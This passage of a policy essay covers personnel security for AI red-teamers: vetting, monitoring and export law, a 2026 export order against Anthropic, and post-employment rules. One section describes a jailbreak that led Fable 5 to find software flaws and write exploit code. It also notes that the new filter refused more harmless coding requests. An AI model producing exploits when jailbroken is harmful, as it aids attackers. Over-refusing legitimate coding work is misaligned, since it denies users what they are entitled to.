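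Defenders of vetting and monitoring can reply that these measures may deter theft even if they can't predict it. A person who expects an investigation may decide not to steal, even if the investigation would have failed. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably deterred some violations and prompted some confessions because people believed the test worked. In one set of 8,784 US Defense Department examinations, 290 people reacted significantly or disclosed relevant information. These figures don't show how many of the 290 were dangerous or how many other people the test had deterred, and the Council was struck by the lack of research on deterrence.

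Surveys provide some indirect evidence. *Deterrence and Prevention-based Model to Mitigate Information Security Insider Threats in Organisations* (2019) surveyed employees of companies that had security policies and agreed to take part. It concluded that employers can control insider threats by combining psychological, managerial and technical measures. But the employees were describing themselves, and someone planning a theft has good reason to give the approved answers. The collection system also used participants' email addresses, which may have made them more cautious.

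The financial study found that many insiders hadn't considered the consequences of their actions, and it recommended making staff more aware that the employer could monitor and prosecute them. That might deter someone who had never thought about getting caught, but it would do less to deter someone too angry or desperate to care. Criminal cases can't show how well such warnings work, because they include only people whom the threat of punishment failed to stop.

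The argument for limiting access is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. If 500 of the 2,000 employees can open a store of exploits, and the two who will turn against the company are as likely as anyone else to be among them, the expected number of those two with access is 0.5. Cutting the group to 50 lowers that number to 0.05 without accusing anyone, a bigger reduction than the original check could achieve. The real benefit may be smaller, since the remaining 50 are probably the most skilled and attractive to a buyer.

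British official guidance favours limiting what insiders can do. NCSC's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders* describes malicious insiders as relatively rare but potentially very damaging, and recommends technical measures to stop people taking data out. NPSA's principles also include limiting the opportunities for insider acts, according to WaterISAC's *Setting the Foundations*. These are expert recommendations rather than controlled comparisons of organisations with strict and loose access. Some best-practice guides claim that their advice would have prevented every case they describe, as *Insight into Insiders and IT* notes, but such claims are easy to make after the event.

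Limits on access can also fail. Martin and Mercer warn that such controls are never completely effective, and that insiders typically gain more access than their jobs require. They cite Edward Snowden, who expanded his own access before taking huge quantities of classified US government information. Still, an employer can test a control by asking a trusted employee to try to copy a protected file, whereas it can't run a similar test of what someone will do in three years.

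The employer can therefore test whether Ines, who maintains the servers that hold the model weights, can copy them without a second person's approval. No such control covers what Tom remembers, so for that the employer has to rely on deterrence and his loyalty.

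## What may an employer ask, watch and refuse?

US law gives a red-teamer nearly the same protection from intrusive checks as any other engineer. Several employment statutes have exceptions for national security, but most apply only when a government agency is involved or has imposed a requirement. An AI developer can't use them just because it considers a job dangerous.

In the earlier examples, Leah builds customer features with the public model and Tom tests an unreleased model without safeguards. Suppose both work for a private company in San Francisco, in jobs that don't require a security clearance. Federal and California laws, which legislators wrote without AI red-teamers in mind, would decide most of what their employer may do.

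### Questions and background reports

An employer that buys a background report from an outside firm must follow the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. It must tell the applicant in a separate document that it wants a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, it must send them a copy so they have a chance to correct mistakes. A federal agency can withhold the copy during an inquiry into someone's eligibility for access to classified information, if the head of the agency finds in writing that sending it would do serious harm. This exception does not cover private employers.

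California adds the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which covers outside firms' reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. The employer must name the firm, describe the nature and scope of the inquiry, and get written authorisation. An applicant who asks for a copy of the report should receive it within three business days after the employer does. If the employer breaks these rules, the applicant can sue for at least $10,000. The Act seems to require a fresh notice for each later report, which would make continuous vetting by an outside firm awkward.

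California also limits what employers may learn and use. An outside background-check firm generally can't report a conviction more than seven years after the case or sentence ended. Employers may ask about convictions only after making a conditional job offer, and must then consider how serious the offence was, how old it is and how it relates to the job. An AI developer therefore couldn't simply adopt IANA's lifetime ban on people convicted of a computer crime. It also couldn't copy the government's use of arrest records in continuous vetting, because a Californian employer generally can't act on an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction, though it may ask about a charge still awaiting trial.

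The "Private SF-86" in the SL5 draft would need cuts for the same reason. It is modelled on a government form that asks about drug use and mental health. California bars most employers from asking applicants about past cannabis use, unless the job requires a federal background investigation or clearance. Disability law prohibits questions about health before a job offer and restricts them afterwards.

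Financial checks are one of the few areas where the difference between Leah and Tom matters. California lets employers use credit reports only for certain kinds of job, including those with access to trade secrets. Tom's job clearly qualifies, but whether Leah's does depends on which company files she can open.

Employers can still check identity, and they have reason to. The US government found that more than 300 American companies had unknowingly hired North Korean remote workers between 2020 and 2022, according to a legal briefing in The National Law Review. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more to try. But federal law bars employers from demanding extra identity or work documents from people because they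 look or sound foreign, so a company that wants stricter checks should apply them to everyone in the same kind of job.

European rules on criminal records are stricter in some respects. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a private employer may process information about convictions only where the law authorises it. In Britain, any employer can ask for a basic certificate, which shows recent or serious convictions, but can request a deeper search only for listed occupations.

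### The complaint about disclosure

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group was complaining about ICRAA when he objected to showing candidates a counter-intelligence assessment. He told senators that its requirements can prevent companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. The notice alone would warn a planted applicant that someone was about to examine his foreign ties. The applicant could then withdraw, and the intelligence service behind him could prepare its next recruit better.

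ICRAA is narrower than this complaint suggests. It mainly covers reports by outside firms, so a company's own investigators can interview references and write a confidential assessment, although they may have to share any public records they collect. The notice and copy rules also don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects misconduct. If Tom's requests to the model made the company suspect him of stealing exploits, it could hire an outside investigator without telling him. The conflict therefore mostly concerns applicants and routine repeat checks, where the employer has no particular suspicion.

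Most flags in those cases will also be wrong, so the right to correct a report matters most there. Searches for foreign ties are especially prone to mistaken identity, because many people with Chinese or Arabic names share the same spelling in the Latin alphabet. Without the right to a copy of the report, an applicant would know that the company had lost interest but not why.

In their Just Security article on vetting foreign talent, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information itself, or that Congress could override the procedural parts of ICRAA for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the rest in place. Either change would answer Lyons's objection, but an innocent applicant would need another way to challenge a mistake, such as a reviewer with access to the whole file. Without one, the case for keeping the present law is stronger.

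### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take a lie-detector test, and from using the results. Tom's employer could not use a polygraph in its screening even if the test were much more accurate.

Government agencies may test their own staff, and federal examiners may test employees of some defence and intelligence contractors for counter-intelligence purposes. The government might therefore test some employees of an AI developer with a Pentagon contract, but the developer could not run the tests itself. The Act also exempts certain private security companies, but only those whose main business is supplying guards, armoured cars or alarm systems. An AI developer with a large internal security team would not qualify.

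A private employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test only when investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to what is missing, and the company must have reasonable grounds to suspect them. It must explain those grounds in writing, and it can't dismiss anyone solely for failing or refusing the test. Even then, California law prevents the employer from requiring it. Limiting tests to suspects makes statistical sense, because the National Research Council's figures show that someone who fails is much more likely to be guilty if other evidence already points to them.

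Britain has no equivalent ban, but an employer there would struggle to show that such unreliable data met the accuracy and fairness rules of data-protection law. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. That probably rules out some automated lie detectors.

### Notice and proportion in monitoring

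US employers have wide freedom to monitor their own computer systems. Federal wiretapping law allows interception when one party to a communication consents, so companies ask staff to accept a monitoring policy. Tom's employer can tell him that it records every request he makes to the unprotected model and compares each one with his assignment. It could log Leah's requests too, although it would have less reason to read them all.

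California requires the consent of everyone taking part before anyone records a confidential conversation, so a company that suspects an employee of bugging a meeting room can't secretly bug the room in return. Hidden video is sometimes lawful. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home had hidden a camera in an office to find out who was using a computer there at night to view pornography. California's Supreme Court held that the camera intruded on the privacy of the two women who worked in the office by day, but it ruled for the home because the home had good cause and ran the camera only at night. OpenAI's camera looks defensible on similar grounds, since it covered one room, where staff had already found a recorder.

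Since 2023, California's privacy law has also required larger companies to tell staff what personal information they collect and why, and to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. From January 2027, further state rules require notice when software largely replaces human judgement in decisions such as suspension or dismissal. Those rules probably wouldn't cover an AI system that only alerts an analyst, but they might cover one that automatically suspended Tom. Employers also generally can't demand access to someone's personal social media, though they may ask for relevant content when investigating misconduct.

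European law assumes that employees can rarely refuse an employer freely, so consent is usually a poor justification for monitoring. Employers must instead show a legitimate purpose, choose a method that fits it and, if the monitoring is intrusive, assess the risks to staff in advance. British law is similar. In Germany, a company with a works council must also reach agreement with it before introducing technology that can monitor employees.

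An employer's reason for monitoring mattered in two rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The court found that Romanian judges had failed to protect his privacy because they had not properly checked whether he knew the extent of the monitoring or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket had used hidden cameras for ten days after large unexplained losses, and the court accepted this because the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft. Under the same reasoning, an employer could more easily defend logging what Tom asks an unprotected model than using software to search all his private messages for signs of resentment.

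### Refusing someone because of nationality

In the US, a company worried about foreign spies usually can't decide on its own to give sensitive jobs only to citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from preferring citizens over permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship soon after becoming eligible. A citizens-only rule is lawful where another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires it.

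People on temporary work visas have weaker protection. That Act does not stop an employer from rejecting them because they aren't citizens. However, California restricts decisions based on immigration status, and courts have disagreed about how far an older federal civil-rights statute protects visa holders. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also prohibits discrimination by national origin, whatever a person's immigration status, so an employer can't treat a Chinese visa holder worse than a French one because of where each was born.

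Title VII's national security exception covers only people who fail a requirement of a government security programme based on a statute or executive order. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act makes an exception for "applicable security regulations established by the United States or the State of California". A developer's own policy qualifies under neither law. The company could refuse Tom a job if he failed to get a clearance that the job legally required, but if he failed its private questionnaire, it would need to show that it judged him on his conduct and conflicts of interest.

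Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on nationality itself, which Title VII does not, so a private British employer must justify even a rule based on citizenship. But the Act's security exception covers any proportionate step to safeguard national security, and its wording does not limit it to government bodies. EU law on racial discrimination does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, though free movement rules separately protect citizens of other member states.

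| Measure | Leah: ordinary engineer | Tom: tests a model without safeguards | Effect of a government security requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit report in California | Only if her job is of a listed kind | Yes, because he handles trade secrets | Can make the check mandatory |
| Polygraph at hiring | No | No | Federal examiners may test staff of some contractors |
| Log of requests to a model | Yes, with notice | Yes, with notice, and with good reason to review it all | Can make the log mandatory |
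| Questions about foreign ties | Lawful if asked of everyone in the job, but hard to justify | Lawful if asked of everyone in the job | Officials ask them for a clearance |
| Citizens-only rule | No | No | Permits the rule where the requirement demands it |

### When access counts as an export

Export law can require an employer to treat staff differently by nationality, which discrimination law would otherwise forbid. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This "deemed export" can happen in a conversation or on a screen. If the technology would need a licence to go to China, an employer needs one to show it to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco.

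The regulations don't treat permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of recording meetings at OpenAI, is a permanent resident, so the rule would not have affected him. Employers sometimes misapply the rule to permanent residents. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export checks to demand unnecessary documents from them.

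The deemed-export rule is hard to apply to AI models. The Biden administration added a control on advanced model weights in January 2025, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the control and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Even when a model is uncontrolled, it may produce controlled information. Suppose Tom asks the unprotected model how a weapon component works and it gives a correct answer that no one has published. If Tom is a foreign person, the company may have made a deemed export when the answer appeared on his screen. Red-teamers face this risk more than other engineers because their job is to draw out dangerous answers. Tools for breaking into computers may raise the same problem, since the regulations cover some technology for developing them, with exceptions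 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have long managed deemed exports with technology control plans, written procedures that set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel think AI developers should adopt such plans, with logs of a model's inputs and outputs instead of the usual logs of stored files.

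A plan can't replace a licence where the law requires one. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until they decide. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Arms-export rules are stricter, because the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel accept that developers may have to exclude some employees from tests meant to elicit weapons information, but would still let those employees use the model for other work.

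### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that he told the company it now needed a licence to supply either model to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", including through deemed exports. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He cited as his authority laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

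SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order made no exception for citizens of allied countries or for Anthropic's own foreign staff. A Canadian engineer who had built Fable's safeguards would have needed a licence to keep testing them, unless she was a permanent US resident.

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, Americans included, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on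 national security grounds. It also warns that Anthropic's business customers could make deemed exports themselves if their foreign staff used internal tools that passed requests to a controlled model.

Anthropic objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people for such a reason would set a standard that, if applied to every company, would halt almost all new releases.

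Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak, which got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested older models on the same material. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If that is right, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published the assessment behind its order.

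Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

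The restriction was a poor match for the problem, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The eventual remedy was a better filter for every user. Nobody had publicly accused a foreign employee of Anthropic of anything. The episode showed that the government can make employees' citizenship decisive overnight, and it could do so again because the settlement covered only two models. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that officials had already considered barring foreign staff at US developers from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected.

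### Citizenship or conduct?

The dispute revived in October after the FBI arrested Alfozan. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed "the lengths that people will go to" to rival American AI (Frudd, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*, 2026). Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called protecting the technology one of the bureau's highest counter-intelligence priorities (The Free Press Journal, *FBI Director Kash Patel Says Protecting American SI Innovation Is 'Critically Important'*). Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should concentrate on hiring US citizens (Infobae, *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores*, 2026). Under present law, an AI developer that made this a general hiring rule would illegally discriminate against permanent residents.

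In January, eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. They argued that vetting can't be enough because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and Beijing intimidates people abroad. They also doubted that the Energy Department could vet so many people. About 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*.

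The argument about intimidation is hard to answer, because a loyal person with an honest past may still give way if someone threatens their parents, and no check at hiring can rule that out. But the danger comes from having family within a government's reach, and citizenship is only a rough guide to that. A citizenship rule aimed at China would not have stopped Joshua Schulte, an American with a clearance, or Peter Williams, who came from Australia, a close US ally.

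Khawam and Schnabel would judge people by their contacts and conduct, and scrutinize them more closely as their access becomes more dangerous, as in the graded screening described earlier. They stress what would be lost by excluding people. They cite figures from MacroPolo, a former think tank on China's economy, showing that 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years before. Of AI researchers educated in China, 72 percent worked at American institutions. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team has said that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers are American, and in April she called for a faster route to citizenship for foreign staff. OpenAI has an obvious interest in hiring from anywhere. The figures also mostly count where people studied, so they include many who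 have since become US citizens.

China is the main alternative for many of these researchers, and it actively recruits them. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that pushing Chinese talent out could squander the American lead. Dismissing a foreign red-teamer has a further drawback, because he takes home what he knows about how safeguards fail.

A hypothetical company illustrates the trade-off in excluding foreign staff. It has 1,400 American and 600 foreign employees, and one in 1,000 Americans and two in 1,000 foreigners will become malicious insiders. The company would therefore expect 1.4 insiders among its American staff and 1.2 among its foreign staff. Dismissing all 600 foreign employees would remove slightly less than half the risk, but about 599 of them would be innocent. If foreign staff were 20 times as likely as Americans to become insiders, dismissing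 them would remove about 90 percent of the risk, and 588 of the 600 would still be innocent. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody has published the real ones.

The arms-export test of "substantive contacts" would cover almost any Chinese engineer who regularly visits her parents in China, so a timid reviewer could in effect turn it into a ban by nationality. Judging people by their contacts also relies on them to disclose their ties, and an intelligence service would tell its recruit to hide them.

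The two approaches can still give opposite answers. Suppose two people apply to join Tom's team. Wei is a Chinese citizen on a work visa whose close family have all moved to Vancouver, and Grace is a US citizen who visits her parents in Shanghai every summer. A citizenship rule would exclude Wei and accept Grace. Reviewers who looked at contacts would question Grace more than Wei, though they might well clear both. Export law would still bar the company from giving Wei access to any technology that needs a licence for China until the government granted one.

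## What may a trained person take, use or say after leaving?

Workers in the United States and Britain may generally take their skills to a new job but must not take their employer's secrets. Suppose Petra, the red-teamer in the first section who resigned on good terms, leaves with a general skill at finding flaws, the memory of an unpublished weakness in one model's safeguards, and an exploit saved on a drive at home.

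She may use her skill for a competitor as soon as she leaves, even if her old employer paid for the training that improved it. The weakness is still the employer's trade secret, even if she has memorised it. The exploit is the simplest case because she has no right to keep it.

Cases are harder when her new employer asks her to test its own model. She is probably using skill if she draws on a general sense of where filters tend to fail, but she is using her old employer's secret if she types in requests from that employer's log, even though the target is another company's model. For cases in between, a court would ask how specific the information is and whether other people in the field already know it.

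### Contracts, trade secrets and paid notice

A confidentiality agreement is a contract not to use or reveal certain information. It can cover material that trade-secret law might not, but it can't make a person's skills company property. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a former securities trader out of his profession. A clause forbidding Petra to use "anything learned about AI safeguards" could fail for the same reason.

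Trade-secret law applies even without a contract. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A court can order the information returned and award damages, and prosecutors can charge deliberate theft, as they did with Peter Williams and Linwei Ding. But under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can't keep someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

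It is less certain how this law would apply to a red-teamer's knowledge. Williams's guilty plea is good evidence that exploits can be trade secrets for a company that sells them. An AI developer that looks for a browser flaw just so it can report it to the browser's maker has a weaker claim, because it doesn't mean to keep the flaw secret for long. A weakness in the developer's own filters is probably a trade secret until the developer fixes it, since attackers would pay to know about it. A well-drafted contract would reduce these doubts.

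Non-compete terms bar a person from working for a rival for some time after leaving. California makes nearly all of them void, and since 2024 that has included agreements signed in other states. The SL5 draft's restrictions on people leaving the most sensitive posts therefore couldn't include a ban on joining a rival in California. Many other states still allow non-competes, because a court struck down a nationwide ban by the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 and the agency later stopped defending it. Non-competes would do little to prevent defection anyway, because a person can defect to a buyer that isn't a rival, as Williams did when he sold exploits to a Russian broker that wasn't competing with his employer.

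During a paid notice period, often called garden leave, a person stays on the payroll for some months without access or duties and can't start a job elsewhere. British courts will enforce garden leave if it is reasonable. A Californian employer can offer the same arrangement but can hardly compel someone to stay. Three months of leave would cost between $80,000 and $212,500 at the salaries Anthropic advertises for cyber red-teamers. It could give engineers time to repair the weaknesses Petra knows about before she works for anyone else.

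| | Talent for finding flaws | Unpublished weakness in safeguards | Saved exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Not covered | Covered while it stays secret | Covered, with a duty to return it |
| Trade-secret law | Not covered | Probably covered while it is open | Covered if its secrecy has value |
| Non-compete | Delays its use by rivals, but void in California | The same | Doesn't recover the copy |
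| Paid notice | Delays its use | Gives the company time to repair it | Doesn't recover the copy |

It is easier to prove that someone took files than that they used or shared what they remembered. A download log can show that Petra copied an exploit, but a rival that suddenly knows about a weakness may have found it independently, which is lawful. This is why lawsuits such as xAI's against a former engineer tend to concern files.

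### Americans who hacked for the United Arab Emirates

These rules protect employers. Governments have gone further and restricted how trained people may use the skill itself. The best-documented example involves three men who did hacking work for the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke had all served in the US armed forces and held security clearances. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Gericke never worked in the intelligence agencies, though news reports often describe all three men as former intelligence operatives. By 2013 all three had joined CyberPoint, an American company that trained and supported a UAE intelligence agency with the US government's permission. That permission barred anyone from targeting Americans and required CyberPoint to get approval before releasing material on breaking into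 networks.

Around the end of 2015, the UAE moved the contract to a local company, DarkMatter, which lacked the expertise to do the work. DarkMatter hired CyberPoint's managers, including the three men, at higher pay. They kept working in the same building, at the same terminals.

Their permission to do this work did not carry over to DarkMatter. CyberPoint had repeatedly told its staff that they would need a new licence to provide such services to DarkMatter, but none of the three obtained one, according to HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M Hacking*, which reprints much of the Justice Department's announcement. Over the next four years, the group they managed built two systems that could break into smartphones without any action by the owner and used them against people around the world, including in the United States.

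Prosecutors relied partly on computer-fraud law, because the group had broken into phones and accounts. Their other charge, under US arms-export rules, is more relevant to the use of skills. An American who helps a foreigner design, operate or use a controlled military item, including through training, is providing a "defense service" and needs a licence. Software specially designed to gather intelligence can be a controlled item, and prosecutors said at least one of DarkMatter's systems was. The men could therefore break the law by giving advice in Abu Dhabi, even if they took no files from the United States.

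HSToday reports that after moving they also sought continued access to CyberPoint's controlled information, some of it from people who still worked there. The licensing charge would have stood even if they had not.

Under the agreement, which prosecutors filed on 14 September 2021, the men admitted the facts and avoided trial. Baier had to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, amounts based on their earnings. For three years, they needed approval before taking any paid work that involved hacking techniques, including conference talks and memoirs. They also promised never to hold a US security clearance again and never to work for the UAE's security agencies or the companies that hack for them. If they complied for the full term, prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charges.

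The State Department separately barred Baier for three years from any trade covered by the arms-export rules. The department wrote in its *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) that it would have refused a licence for some of the work. Baier settled without admitting or denying the department's allegations, although he had already admitted the underlying facts under oath.

The agreement didn't protect the men from private lawsuits. Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, sued them and DarkMatter, alleging that the UAE had hired them to target her and other perceived dissidents, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon dismissed parts of her suit and let the rest proceed (*Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2025).

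Bobby Chesney, a law professor, called the case "a loud statement" that the Justice Department took such work seriously, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. The outcome was also lenient, since nobody went to prison. Because the men settled, no judge had to decide whether the defence-services theory was right.

The theory would already apply to an American red-teamer who helped a foreign security service build a hacking system, even if she had never worked for the government. It might not apply if she taught that service to use an ordinary AI model more effectively, because the model was not specially designed for intelligence work.

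### The law on former intelligence employees

At the time of the agreement, US intelligence staff had few duties of this kind after leaving. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*, an earlier rule required people cleared for the most sensitive intelligence to report jobs with foreign governments for up to two years.

Congress replaced that rule in March 2022 and tightened it that December. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers people, including contractors, in posts that an agency has designated because of their access to exceptionally sensitive matters. For 30 months after leaving such a post, they may not do security, intelligence or military work for any foreign government, or for a company that a foreign government controls or largely finances. For China, Russia, North Korea,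 Iran, Cuba and Syria, the ban is permanent. Anyone who later takes such work for another country must report it on accepting the job and every year afterwards. A deliberate breach carries up to five years in prison.

An agency head can waive either ban for up to five years at a time. Before December 2024, officials would waive the permanent ban only if refusing would gravely damage US intelligence operations. The agency head now needs to find only that a waiver won't harm national security. Time under a waiver doesn't count toward the 30-month ban.

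Post-employment restrictions are meant to control expertise as well as documents. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was concerned that foreign governments could gain access to the "experience and expertise" of former employees, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*.

The law would have fitted the UAE case badly. It wouldn't have covered Gericke, who had never worked for an intelligence agency. Baier had been at CyberPoint since 2012 and Adams since 2010, so if they had held designated posts, the 30-month ban would have ended before they started at DarkMatter in 2016. It would instead have applied to their first years at CyberPoint, when they were serving the same government with US permission. By 2016 only the duty to report would have remained, though that might still have helped, because officials could have asked about a licence.

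### Could similar rules cover AI red-teamers?

The strongest reason to copy the law is that neither contracts nor trade-secret law covers skill. If Petra agreed to train a hostile state's hackers using only her general knowledge, her old employer might have no claim against her. A narrow law could cover that case by restricting work for foreign governments, while leaving her free to join any private competitor. It could also give staff notice and time to decline. ODNI's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, for example, gives intelligence staff between 30 and 60 days after written notice to opt out of a designated post and its restrictions.

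The first objection concerns what Petra agreed to. Intelligence officers choose to serve a government and learn much of their trade from its secrets. Petra could find browser flaws before she joined, a skill she learned in a public field with its own conferences and courses. Her skill alone could not easily justify a law that restricted her but not an equally skilled person at an ordinary security firm.

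Her inside knowledge of the company is a better justification for restrictions, but it goes out of date. Suppose engineers fix half of the remaining weaknesses she knows about every six months. After 30 months, about 3 percent would still work. A permanent ban would make little sense for knowledge that ages so fast. Knowledge of how a company guards its model weights may last longer.

The definition of foreign work would also need changing. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a foreign government, and some of its testing concerns national security. If the law were copied directly, a red-teamer who left OpenAI for the institute would need a waiver, even though OpenAI already gives the institute unreleased models. A law that treated allies and rivals alike could weaken independent testing.

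A new offence would have the least effect on people who intend to commit crimes. Williams sold exploits while he still worked for Trenchant, and the BlackCat attackers worked for a criminal group, so it would have added little to the laws they were already breaking. It is more likely to influence someone like Baier, who took a well-paid job with a real company doing work he had previously done legally.

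On balance, the case for a duty to report is stronger than the case for a ban. For perhaps two years after leaving, people who had held designated posts would have to tell a government office before doing security work for a foreign state outside a list of allies. The office could then warn them about licences or hostile employers. A ban could be limited to a few countries and to the few people who had worked with unprotected models or the weights. Legislators would have to write both rules, because a Californian employer can't impose a ban by contract. They would also need to decide what happens to a Chinese researcher who goes home, since a lifelong ban on working for the Chinese government would burden her much more than an American.

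### Whistleblowing and OpenAI's exit agreements

Rules for people who leave must not treat whistleblowers as defectors. Both may reveal something their employer wanted to keep secret, but a lawful whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, and doesn't need to hand over more than the recipient requires.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements made even ordinary criticism of the company risky. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to disparage OpenAI and could not mention that the promise existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which for some people were worth most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign.

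After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI dropped the terms for departing employees and released most former employees from their promises. That July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to rewards for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

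The non-disparagement terms mainly stopped people from criticising the company. They weren't needed to keep exploits or filter weaknesses secret, because ordinary confidentiality terms already covered those. If the non-disparagement terms had stayed in force, a former red-teamer could have lost her savings for saying she thought a model's testing was inadequate, even if she gave no technical detail.

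### SB 53 and its gaps

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars the largest AI developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by a "covered employee". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Tom, who tests what an unprotected model can do to a browser, probably qualifies.

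Such an employee may report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. A contract that prevents the report is unlawful, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), which reproduces the statute. If Tom were dismissed and sued, he would first have to show that his report had probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway.

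Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them. If OpenAI had had such a channel when staff first warned about its security, its board would have been regularly informed of the complaints covered by the law.

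LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often rely on them for red-teaming. New York's general whistleblower law covers more of these people. SB 53 also doesn't expressly mention former employees, so someone who reports a danger only after resigning may have to argue that it applies.

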